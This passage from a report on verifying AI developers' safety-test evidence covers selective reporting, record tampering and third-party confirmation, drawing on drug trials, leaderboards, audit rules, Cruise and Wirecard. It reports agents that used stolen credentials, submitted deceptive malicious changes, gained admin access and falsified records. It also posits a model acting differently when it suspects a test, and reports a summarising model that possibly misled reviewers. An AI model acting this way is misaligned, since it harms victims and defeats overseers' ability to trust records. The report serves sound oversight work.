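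Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for a sample of one. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the noise is below *x*. Selection helps if −log *F* is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards) and harms if it is log-convex (its logarithm curves upwards). Selection makes no difference only for the Gumbel distribution, where that logarithm is a straight line.

The reviewer must know, or be able to work out, how many results the best one was chosen from. In one version of the model, the evaluator cannot see that number but correctly deduces it from what each extra result costs the sender and what the sender could gain. Few reviewers know this much about a developer. A reviewer who mistakes the best of five results for the only one will overestimate the true value by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

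When a developer reports a numerical score, the reviewer can allow for selection by requiring a higher one. The reviewer cannot do this for Larch's batch without changing the test, because no result is better than zero deletions in 50 runs. Reviewers should therefore be especially wary of selection in pass-or-fail reports, which are common in safety work.

### Antidepressant trials

Outsiders can rarely compare what an organisation published with all the evidence it had. Drug research is an exception, because companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to it. In 2008 a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues,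 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs.

In both studies, the FDA judged about half the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo. Turner and colleagues counted a trial as transparently published if the article agreed with the FDA's verdict. Nearly all the positive trials met this standard, but most of the others did not. The effect sizes below are the drugs' average advantage over placebo, in standard deviations.

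| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials without a positive result that companies published transparently | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

In the journals, the average effect of the older drugs looked about a third larger than it was. The exaggeration varied greatly between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalysed the 2008 data, the results of 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. The unpublished share ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. A reviewer who applied an average discount to every drug would therefore have been wrong about many of them.

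Among the newer drugs, both positive trials of vilazodone were published in journals, but none of its five negative trials were. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine were published together in a single article with a positive conclusion. The analysis did not follow the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would not have produced a significant result. A reviewer who only counted missing trials would have missed this, because both trials were published.

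When Turner and colleagues restricted the analysis to doses the FDA had clearly approved, the gap for the newer drugs disappeared. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so the restriction removes much of the unfavourable evidence that companies had reason to hide. The main analysis is probably the better guide to selective publication, though it covers only four drugs.

The antidepressant case is milder than Larch's because the average benefit remained after the correction. Half the trials were positive, so leaving out many of the others exaggerated the average benefit but did not create it. But a safety reviewer is often looking for a rare failure, and leaving out 2% of the runs can turn a 2% failure rate into zero.

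### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

The closest measured case in AI concerns chatbots' performance rather than their safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had privately tested several variants of a model and published only one score. From about 5,800 comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate board for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked for Cohere, a developer that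 competes on the leaderboard.

To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Chance can easily explain this gap, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A developer that keeps only the higher score therefore gets a result inflated by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance alone explains less easily.

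The size of the gain from testing many variants is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for the best of 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points for the best of 20 in the main text, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation relied on an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would beat their average by about 14 points through luck alone.

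Much of the remaining disagreement comes from mixing up luck with real differences between variants. If the variants really differ, testing 27 of them helps the developer find a better one, which LMArena regards as a benefit of the site. The score is then fair if the developer releases that variant and new votes remove the effect of luck. It is misleading if the public gets a different version, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the tested and released versions would match. LMArena also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit several variants.

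Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, but under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. If the votes behind a score came before the model's release, the site labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the result.

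A safety reviewer can use fresh data in the same way. Suppose Larch shows only the best of five batches, which leaves the reviewer with an 18% probability that the model is unsafe. The reviewer asks for one more batch of 50 on the version Larch will release, and Larch agrees beforehand to report the result whatever it is. If the batch is clean, the probability falls to about 8%. The reviewer has learned about as much from this batch as from a first batch reported without selection.

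### Samples that look random

When a developer sends only some of its records, a reviewer may check whether they resemble the rest, for example whether Larch's 60 transcripts contain the same mix of tasks, dates and lengths as the other 340. This check can expose crude selection, but Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* that someone who cheats carefully can pass it.

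They imagined a lender whose approval rate was 20 percentage points higher for one group of applicants than for another. The lender published 200 of its 1,000 decisions, using an algorithm to choose a sample that made it look fair while keeping the applicants' incomes looking natural. In the published sample, the gap was less than 10 points.

A reviewer then compared the incomes with those in an independent sample of 200 applicants. With the lender's best settings, the reviewer's statistical tests raised an alarm about 5% of the time. They were set to raise false alarms at that same rate on honest samples, so they were essentially no help. Simpler ways of choosing the sample were easier to detect. Fukuchi and colleagues found similar results with two real datasets, one on criminal defendants' risk scores and one on people's incomes.

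The reviewer in the loan example could see who the other applicants were, but not which of them got loans. The reviewer could have estimated the gap directly from even a modest random sample of the decisions. Likewise, 30 transcripts drawn at random from the full list would give Larch's reviewer better evidence of honest selection than any resemblance between the 60 and the rest.

### Which safety results developers publish

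Nobody appears to have made a comparison like the Turner team's antidepressant study for dangerous-capability tests, because no outside body holds a full set of developers' results. Recent studies mostly count what is in published documents. This is weaker evidence, because a topic may be missing if the developer never ran a test, ran one and left it out, or published it elsewhere.

The largest of these studies, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers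 did.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers and found that they gave low priority to disclosing matters that only they know well, such as where their data came from and the labour behind it, unless disclosure helped to sell the product or satisfy a rule. That suggests neglect more than concealment. The study left out biosecurity and similar dangers, where a bad result could delay a release and the incentive to conceal may be stronger.

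Developers would be expected to test for child safety, but their documents on it are uneven too. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), reviews the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. OpenAI's document for DALL-E 3, an older image generator, covered explicit content but not children, and several popular systems, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no such document at all. The paper notes that missing documentation does not prove that safeguards are missing.

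*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the amount of safety language depends more on who made the model than on its popularity or technical features. Meta and Google used more safety terms than Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Many safety sections gave only general warnings and did not describe the tests or the failures developers had observed, so a keyword count could rank a long disclaimer above a short table of bad results.

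These studies show that published safety documents cover an uneven selection of topics, but not how often developers withheld bad results. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for daily tests of language models, states that developers publish the benchmarks on which they do well and withhold weaker results, but it cites earlier papers for this rather than a new count. The private variants on Chatbot Arena remain better evidence, because Singh and colleagues could observe tests whose scores never became public.

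### Registering tests and reporting every run

Medicine responded to selective reporting mainly by making researchers register trials before starting them. The US government opened a public registry in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 leading journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A federal law made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably explain much of the improvement in antidepressant reporting, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved it anyway. Enforcement is weak. The government has left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or never.

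*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes something similar for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer would register the harms it will test for, the failure rate it wants to detect, how it will choose its samples, and what result would change its decision. Larch's example suggests also registering the exact model version, the number of runs, and the rule for when the developer may discard a batch.

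The plan also needs to specify the scoring method, because a developer could report every run and still mislead by trying several scoring methods and describing only one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests how measured safety changes with the software around a model, such as the tools that let it act as an agent. Its exploratory analysis varies nine choices about how to analyse the data, in 384 combinations, and finds that the choice of scoring method can create an apparent effect or reverse it.

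Registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine, because a developer can run 50 tests in an afternoon and register the plan only if it likes the result, whereas a drug company can hardly run a secret trial with 400 patients before registering the official one. The remedy is to combine registration with a report of every run, which a reviewer can check by tracing. The report can leave out transcripts. For Larch, it would need only one line per batch, giving the date, the model version, the number of runs and the number of deletions. Those five lines could change the reviewer's estimate from 18% to either 0.2% or more than 99.9%.

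How much reviewers learn about earlier runs currently depends on the access they negotiate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, the developer makes statements about its internal tests, including any conflicting results. The middle level adds the methods, how often the developer ran the tests, and the sample sizes. The highest gives reviewers full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. The middle level is enough for most of the calculations above, and it reveals much less hazardous or confidential material than the highest.

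Standard formats help less with this problem. The system in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers published test results into a common format, so it cannot include unpublished ones. The paper warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as a sign of good testing, when it measures only how fully they documented the tests. A developer could score highly by fully documenting one of its five batches and omitting the other four.

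Large developers are not widely known to register their safety tests publicly in advance or to report every run. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues list a protocol for it, PREP-eval, as forthcoming in 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous, is a partial step toward these practices. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts it among early efforts to build better testing, along with work by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but finds that these efforts pay less attention to whether samples are large enough and represent real use.

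Even without a public registry, the reviewer and the developer can agree in writing, before a test starts, on the model version, the number of runs, the scoring rule and what they will publish if the result is bad. The agreement won't cover tests the developer has already run, so the reviewer should ask for a list of those at the same time.

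## Checking whether records were altered

A developer could hand over every transcript, report every batch and still mislead a reviewer by changing the transcripts' contents. Larch did this accidentally when an employee's script removed the chain of thought from each transcript. Tracing would not have caught the change, because every transcript Larch sent would still have matched a run on the rental company's bill.

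### When an auditor has to check for changes

The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in spotting forged documents. But if something suggests that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them, paragraph .09 of AS 1105 requires them to change their planned tests or add new ones, and to work out what this means for the rest of the audit. Paragraph .29 sets a similar duty when two pieces of evidence conflict. If a lease in the company's files gives the rent as $40,000 and the landlord's copy gives it as $60,000, the auditor has to find out which is right and whether to trust the other contracts in the same files.

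Checking only the documents that show signs of alteration is reasonable when most documents are genuine and each check costs money. This works less well for electronic files, because deleting three rows from a spreadsheet usually leaves no visible trace.

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) added a rule that does not depend on such signs. Paragraph .10A covers information that a company received from outside and passed to the auditor in electronic form, such as purchase orders, shipping documents and records of customers' payments. Earlier standards had not specified what auditors should do with this information. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that follow the calendar year, it first applies to audits of 2026.

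The auditor first has to learn where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made before handing it over. The auditor must then either test the information for changes and evaluate their effect, or test the controls that protect it.

Staff at the PCAOB, the audit regulator, worked through three cases in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). In one, an auditor checks whether a company's recorded sales happened by comparing all its settled sales with customers' payments. The company gets the payment data from its bank through an automatic daily feed. Its accounting system converts the data into another format and stores it, and the auditor receives the converted version. The auditor has to test the payment data too, because someone could have added the same false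 entry to both the sales and the payments, and the comparison would not reveal it.

The staff say the auditor can check this by comparing a selection of payments with the bank's statements or by testing the company's controls over receiving, converting and storing the data. In the example, either check is enough if it finds no problem.

The comparison depends on the bank statements being reliable, and the company supplies those too, by downloading them from the bank's website. The auditor in the example has already found them reliable during separate work on the company's cash. Without that work, the auditor would be comparing two files that the same people could have edited. The comparison also cannot reveal payments deleted from the company's data, because it starts from that data, but this matters little when the concern is invented sales.

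Audit firms complained that the new rule was unclear. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents the auditors of US public companies, asked the PCAOB to delay paragraph .10A by a year. It argued that firms could read the rule in a way that added large costs for little benefit. It also noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had called for guidance in August 2024, but none had appeared.

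The regulator kept the date and replied in September with the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Auditors may skip the separate test if they conclude that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. They base this judgement on the risk of error in the accounts, the importance of the information and the results of their other work. The staff's example is a large number of small suppliers' invoices that the company stores as PDFs exactly as they arrive.

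The reply addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about clarity, because auditors still have to decide what counts as "remote". They may base that decision partly on what they know about how the company handled the files, and much of that knowledge may come from the company itself.

The bill that Larch's reviewer used for tracing is the kind of file that paragraph .10A covers. If Larch forwards it as a spreadsheet, someone could have removed the rows for awkward runs. The risk is too great to ignore because the whole test of completeness depends on that file. The reviewer could watch Larch's staff download a fresh copy from the rental company's website, then compare its total with the amount Larch paid.

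### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials that day. This figure comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise published the firm's main findings in January 2024. The employees giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let the "video speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the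 whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

One of those meetings was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the part of the video showing the dragging did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission then or in a further report ten days after the crash.

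The California Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its order suspending Cruise's permits that the footage Cruise presented ended at the taxi's first stop. The department heard about the second movement from NHTSA, a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023). According to SFBay, it got the rest of the video on 13 October after asking for it. Cruise, however, told The Robot Report that it had shown the department the complete video.

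The state's Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates driverless taxis, received only a phone call that day. In a declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the person who took the call recalled being told that the taxi had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. This account was accurate about the first stop but omitted everything that happened afterward.

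NHTSA reports that it found the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. The agency had a copy that it could replay and compare with what Cruise had written. The Department of Motor Vehicles then learned of the omission because the two agencies talked to each other. Officials who only watch a video in a meeting cannot check afterwards what they saw, which helps explain why the department and Cruise could still disagree about it weeks later.

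The fines came to about $2.1 million in total:

- The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum. Cruise had first proposed $75,000, according to a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting.
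- Federal prosecutors imposed a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year agreement, and can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks it.

The Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. Cruise also amended four other crash reports to add missing detail, which shows why an auditor who finds one misleading document has to reconsider the others from the same source.

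Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise paid to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The firm concentrated on the briefings and the charge concerned the written report, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but the firm's conclusion was milder.

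### Summaries, excerpts and missing times

An AI developer's account of an incident can omit the worst part, as Cruise's did, and the reviewer's best protection is again the original record. For an AI agent, that record is the full transcript, including the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it.

Larch's model might write, "This path looks fake, so it's probably a test. I'd better not delete anything." A summary might read, "The model examined the path and decided not to delete anything." The summary is true, but it leaves out the model's suspicion, as Larch's script did.

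Summaries can mislead even when nobody has a motive to distort them. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the Hugging Face transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project, with an innocent-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The reviewers found that the model's summaries were often written from the point of view of the agent they described. In another case, the model reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

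About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. But the reviewers had the raw transcripts and could check any doubtful passage against them, which a reviewer with only the summaries could not have done.

Excerpts can mislead by leaving out what surrounds them. Larch might send the 40 lines in which its model refuses to delete a file but omit the later lines in which the model deletes it. If a full transcript is too long or too sensitive to hand over, the reviewer should at least choose where the excerpts begin and end.

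Some cuts leave signs. Software that runs a model can count tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes. If Larch's software counted 100,000 tokens written during a run and the transcript contains 62,000, the reviewer can ask about the other 38,000. Step numbers may also skip, or an agent may refer to an earlier result that appears nowhere in the file. An auditor who saw such signs would have to follow them up under paragraph .09.

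Timestamps for each action can also reveal missing records. If a model normally acts every 20 seconds and the transcript jumps from 14:02 to 14:31, either something slow happened or part of the record is missing. The Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so a cut in the middle would have left no such jump. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times afterwards, but these estimates are a weaker check than recorded times would have been.

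### What the attestation was worth

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no evidence of redaction. Their observation supports OpenAI's statement only to the extent that a redaction would have left signs they could notice.

In the final test of completeness, the reviewers searched the transcripts for the agent actions behind 100 messages on the message board and found the exact action for 93. If OpenAI had cut a fifth of these actions from the transcripts, the chance of finding 93 or more would have been about 1 in 3,600. The test was meant to find missing transcripts, but it also provides strong evidence against heavy cutting inside them, at least for this kind of action.

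The reviewers could not check the chain of thought this way, because no other system kept a copy of it. If someone had deleted a paragraph of reasoning, every message would still have matched its action. The reviewers therefore relied mostly on OpenAI's assurance that the reasoning had not been altered.

The content of the transcripts is some indirect evidence that they were not altered. In some of them, agents acknowledge that the attack was outside their task, which a company editing to protect its reputation would have wanted to remove. It would also have been difficult to edit about 1,300 very long transcripts by hand in a few weeks without leaving signs, although a script could have removed every mention of a particular secret. OpenAI probably did not rewrite the agents' reasoning, but the evidence that it didn't make a few narrow cuts is weaker.

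OpenAI's attestation could not establish whether the records were accurate, because agents had falsified small parts of some of them. The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI made it on 20 July and agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but did not see any succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out.

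### Fixing the content of a record

Tamper-evident logging, if used early on, would reduce reviewers' need to rely on such judgements. It allows others to detect changes to a record, although it does not prevent them.

Most systems use a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation and get the same result. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

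Larch could use hashes to link its 400 runs in a chain. When the first run ends, the software hashes its transcript. When the next run ends, the software joins the previous hash to the new transcript and hashes the two together, and so on:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the transcript of run *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The last hash, *h*₄₀₀, depends on every transcript and on their order. If someone edits run 217, its hash changes and so does every later one.

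The chain gives no protection if only Larch holds it. Someone at Larch could edit run 217, recalculate the 184 hashes from there to the end in moments, and show the reviewer a chain with no visible fault. Larch could prevent this by sending its latest hash to an outsider every evening. The outsider would receive 64 characters and learn nothing about the tests, but Larch could no longer change an earlier transcript undetected. It could still change that day's transcripts before sending the hash, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

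A reviewer needs all the transcripts to check a chain from beginning to end, but a hash tree lets them check one transcript without seeing the others. Larch hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains at the top. To prove that a transcript was among the 400, Larch supplies it with at most nine other hashes, and the reviewer uses them to calculate the hashes from that transcript up to the top.

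This makes random sampling safer. The reviewer gets the top hash first, then draws 30 run numbers and asks for those transcripts. Larch can keep the other 370 confidential, but it cannot edit any of the 30 after learning which were drawn.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment fixes a statement before anyone else can read it. Larch could give the reviewer a hash of its test plan before the test and reveal the plan afterwards. The reviewer then hashes the revealed plan, and if the two hashes match, Larch has not changed the plan.

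A plain hash does not keep a short statement secret. The number of deletions in a batch of 50 runs has only 51 possible values, so anyone could hash all 51 and see which one matches. Larch therefore adds a long random number to the statement before hashing it, and reveals both together later.

Larch can still refuse to reveal a statement, and it can make several commitments. If it committed separately to the results of five batches and revealed only a clean one, that result would be authentic, but the reviewer would be no better off than with any other best-of-five report. Whoever receives the commitments should number them and tell the reviewer how many there are.

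### Copies held by a third party

If Larch deletes the transcript of run 217, the reviewer can use the hashes to show that it is missing, but not to recover its contents. An outside custodian that receives a copy of each transcript as the run ends could still supply it. The reviewer then has to trust the custodian's security and its independence from Larch.

Transcripts may contain trade secrets or dangerous instructions, so Larch may want to encrypt them before sending them to the custodian. The custodian then cannot read them, and if Larch loses the key or refuses to hand it over, no other outsider can either. To prevent this, a second outsider could hold a copy of the key.

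| What happens at Larch | Only Larch holds the hashes | An outsider holds the latest hash | An outsider holds full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a transcript after the deposit | Larch can hide it | The reviewer can detect it | The reviewer can also recover the original |
| Someone deletes a transcript after the deposit | Larch can hide it | The reviewer can detect it | The reviewer can also recover the original |
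| A script drops the chain of thought before the deposit | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| The software never logs a run | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| The log gives the wrong model version | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

None of these methods can correct a record that was wrong or incomplete when Larch deposited it. They also show only the latest time at which the record could have been created. If someone invented a transcript at noon, dated it to the previous week and deposited it at one o'clock, the hash would prove only that the transcript existed by one o'clock.

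If Cruise had deposited a hash of its written report on the afternoon it was filed, the hash could have been used to confirm that the omission was there from the start. A hash of the complete video would have been more useful, because any regulator could have used it to check that its copy was complete. Neither hash could have established what officials saw on their screens during the meeting.

Developers should therefore record each action as close to its source as possible. From a system the agent cannot reach, Larch's software could send every action to an outside log as it happens, before any script cleans the text. In the Hugging Face case, such a log might have kept some of the activity that container resets erased. It might not have covered the message board, because OpenAI had not meant its package store to carry messages.

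A reviewer who arrives after an incident can't prevent earlier changes to the records, but can detect later ones by asking for a hash of every relevant file on the first day of the review, before revealing which files matter most. Producing the hashes takes the developer little time and reveals no trade secrets. If a file that arrives three weeks later has a different hash, the reviewer can ask what changed. The developer may have a good reason, such as removing a customer's name, and can support it by letting the reviewer compare the two versions on site at the developer.

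## Getting evidence that does not pass through the organisation

An unaltered record may still have been wrong from the start, so a reviewer also needs evidence from outside the organisation. Auditors get it by directly questioning outsiders, such as banks and customers, and by repeating some of the company's work themselves.

### Writing to the bank

An external confirmation is a written answer that a third party sends directly to the auditor. If a company's accounts show $30 million in cash, the auditor can write to the bank and ask for the balance. The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, whose current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), the regulator issued the new version partly because it kept finding problems with auditors' use of confirmations and had punished some auditors for losing control of the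 process.

To keep control, the auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends each request and receives each reply. The company should have no chance to intercept or change anything on the way. The auditor must also choose someone who knows the answer and make sure the address is right. Fortune (2020) recounts that when auditors wanted to confirm an account held by Parmalat, an Italian food company, Parmalat gave them an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers.

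Several other rules in the standard guard against a false or worthless reply:

- If the auditor knows something that casts doubt on an outsider's objectivity, the auditor should take it into account when deciding whom to ask.
- A reply from an unexpected address, or without a signature or a copy of the original request, may be a sign of tampering.
- If the reply goes to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor should ask the sender to send it again, directly.
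- An oral answer alone counts as no answer.

The wording of the request also affects how strong the evidence is. The auditor can state the balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because the bank has to look up the figure, but fewer recipients reply. The weakest kind of request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. No reply may mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter, so the PCAOB does not accept these requests as enough evidence on their own. An AI developer's report that no customer has complained is weak for the same reason, since the customers may not have checked for problems.

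### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's main share index. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), it announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Money in an escrow account is held by a third party, in this case a trustee. EY had audited Wirecard for a decade.

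Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that much of what they owed it went into the escrow accounts. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore firm, and the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank there. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, people with first-hand knowledge said that EY did not ask OCBC about the money between 2016 and 2018. EY instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee.

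Germany's parliament later appointed investigators to examine EY's files. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) lists the evidence they found for the partner business in 2015 to 2017, including letters from the partners and the trustee confirming balances, unsigned spreadsheets of transaction volumes, and screenshots of test purchases in the partners' systems. EY also visited one partner a year. Much of this evidence came from outside Wirecard, so it nominally ranked above internal records, but none of it came from the bank that was supposed to hold the money.

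EY nearly discovered the fraud at Wirecard in 2016, when the trustee's first reply did not confirm the €150 million that Wirecard had reported. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that this reply covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). The trustee confirmed the €150 million the same day, in an email to Wirecard. Under today's American standard, an auditor would have to ask the trustee to resend that reply directly to the auditor. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, testified that he forged the trustee's confirmations himself in later years. He was also one of the managers EY questioned to understand how the partner business worked.

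EY's own background checks in 2016 contained two further warnings. R. Shanmugaratnam, who had signed one of the trustee's confirmations, was also company secretary of a firm in the same group as Senjo, one of the partners. A credit agency put the annual revenue of another partner, Al Alam, at $3 million, while Al Alam's own figures were in the hundreds of millions. Rödl & Partner found no sign in the files for 2015 to 2017 that EY had followed up either warning. Alkhatib (2025), in *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years’ jail for S’porean over offences*, reports that a Singapore court convicted Shanmugaratnam on 13 counts of falsifying accounts, linked to nearly €1.1 billion.

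### What KPMG could not verify

After press reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG wrote in its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (27 April 2020) that it could not determine whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. About €1 billion of the partners' payments had supposedly gone into the escrow accounts in those years. KPMG asked for bank statements or confirmations from the bank and received none. It was told that the trustee had ended the relationship and no longer answered Wirecard's enquiries.

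KPMG found that the balances in Wirecard's books matched the trustee's letters exactly, but a match was almost guaranteed because Wirecard's accountants had taken the balances from those letters each quarter. KPMG could trace only €85 million of payments, about 8% of the total, to bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary.

By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In March 2020 an employee at a branch of one bank told visiting KPMG staff that the bank held the balances for Wirecard. KPMG also saw scans of letters in which both banks confirmed this to EY. But KPMG wanted letters sent directly to it by the departments that normally handle such requests, and would not vouch for the scans without them. It was told that the coronavirus pandemic had delayed the letters. Eight weeks after KPMG's report, Wirecard announced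 that the money was missing.

The NZ Herald reported that the KPMG partner who led the work told German MPs it was "not rocket science". In March 2023 Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018 and took action against the audit firm and five auditors. Seven other auditors had already given up their licences, which ended their cases.

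EY had plenty of evidence from third parties, but most of them had ties to Wirecard or depended on it for business. A reviewer should ask whoever holds the item in question, and find that party's address independently of the organisation under review.

### Repeating the organisation's tests

Some claims can't be checked against an outsider's records. No outsider records how often Larch's model deletes files, for example, so a reviewer has to measure it. Auditors call a similar step reperformance, which the PCAOB defines in AS 1105 as independently carrying out a procedure that company staff originally performed. An auditor might repeat the company's matching of invoices to delivery notes. This is usually better evidence than watching the staff do it, because people may work more carefully when an auditor is watching.

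The reviewer could repeat Larch's 50-run test with the same instructions and scoring rule. If Larch reported no deletions and the reviewer sees four, either the report is wrong or the two set-ups differ. But a repeated test keeps any fault in the original design, such as Larch's practice of counting a run as a pass when a software error stopped it.

Outside evaluators often design their own tests. They choose the tasks and the scoring, know how many batches they ran, and see every result, so the developer can't run five batches and report only the best one.

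### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model, the final one and one it called "railfree", presumably with some safeguards removed. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about its key safety claims.

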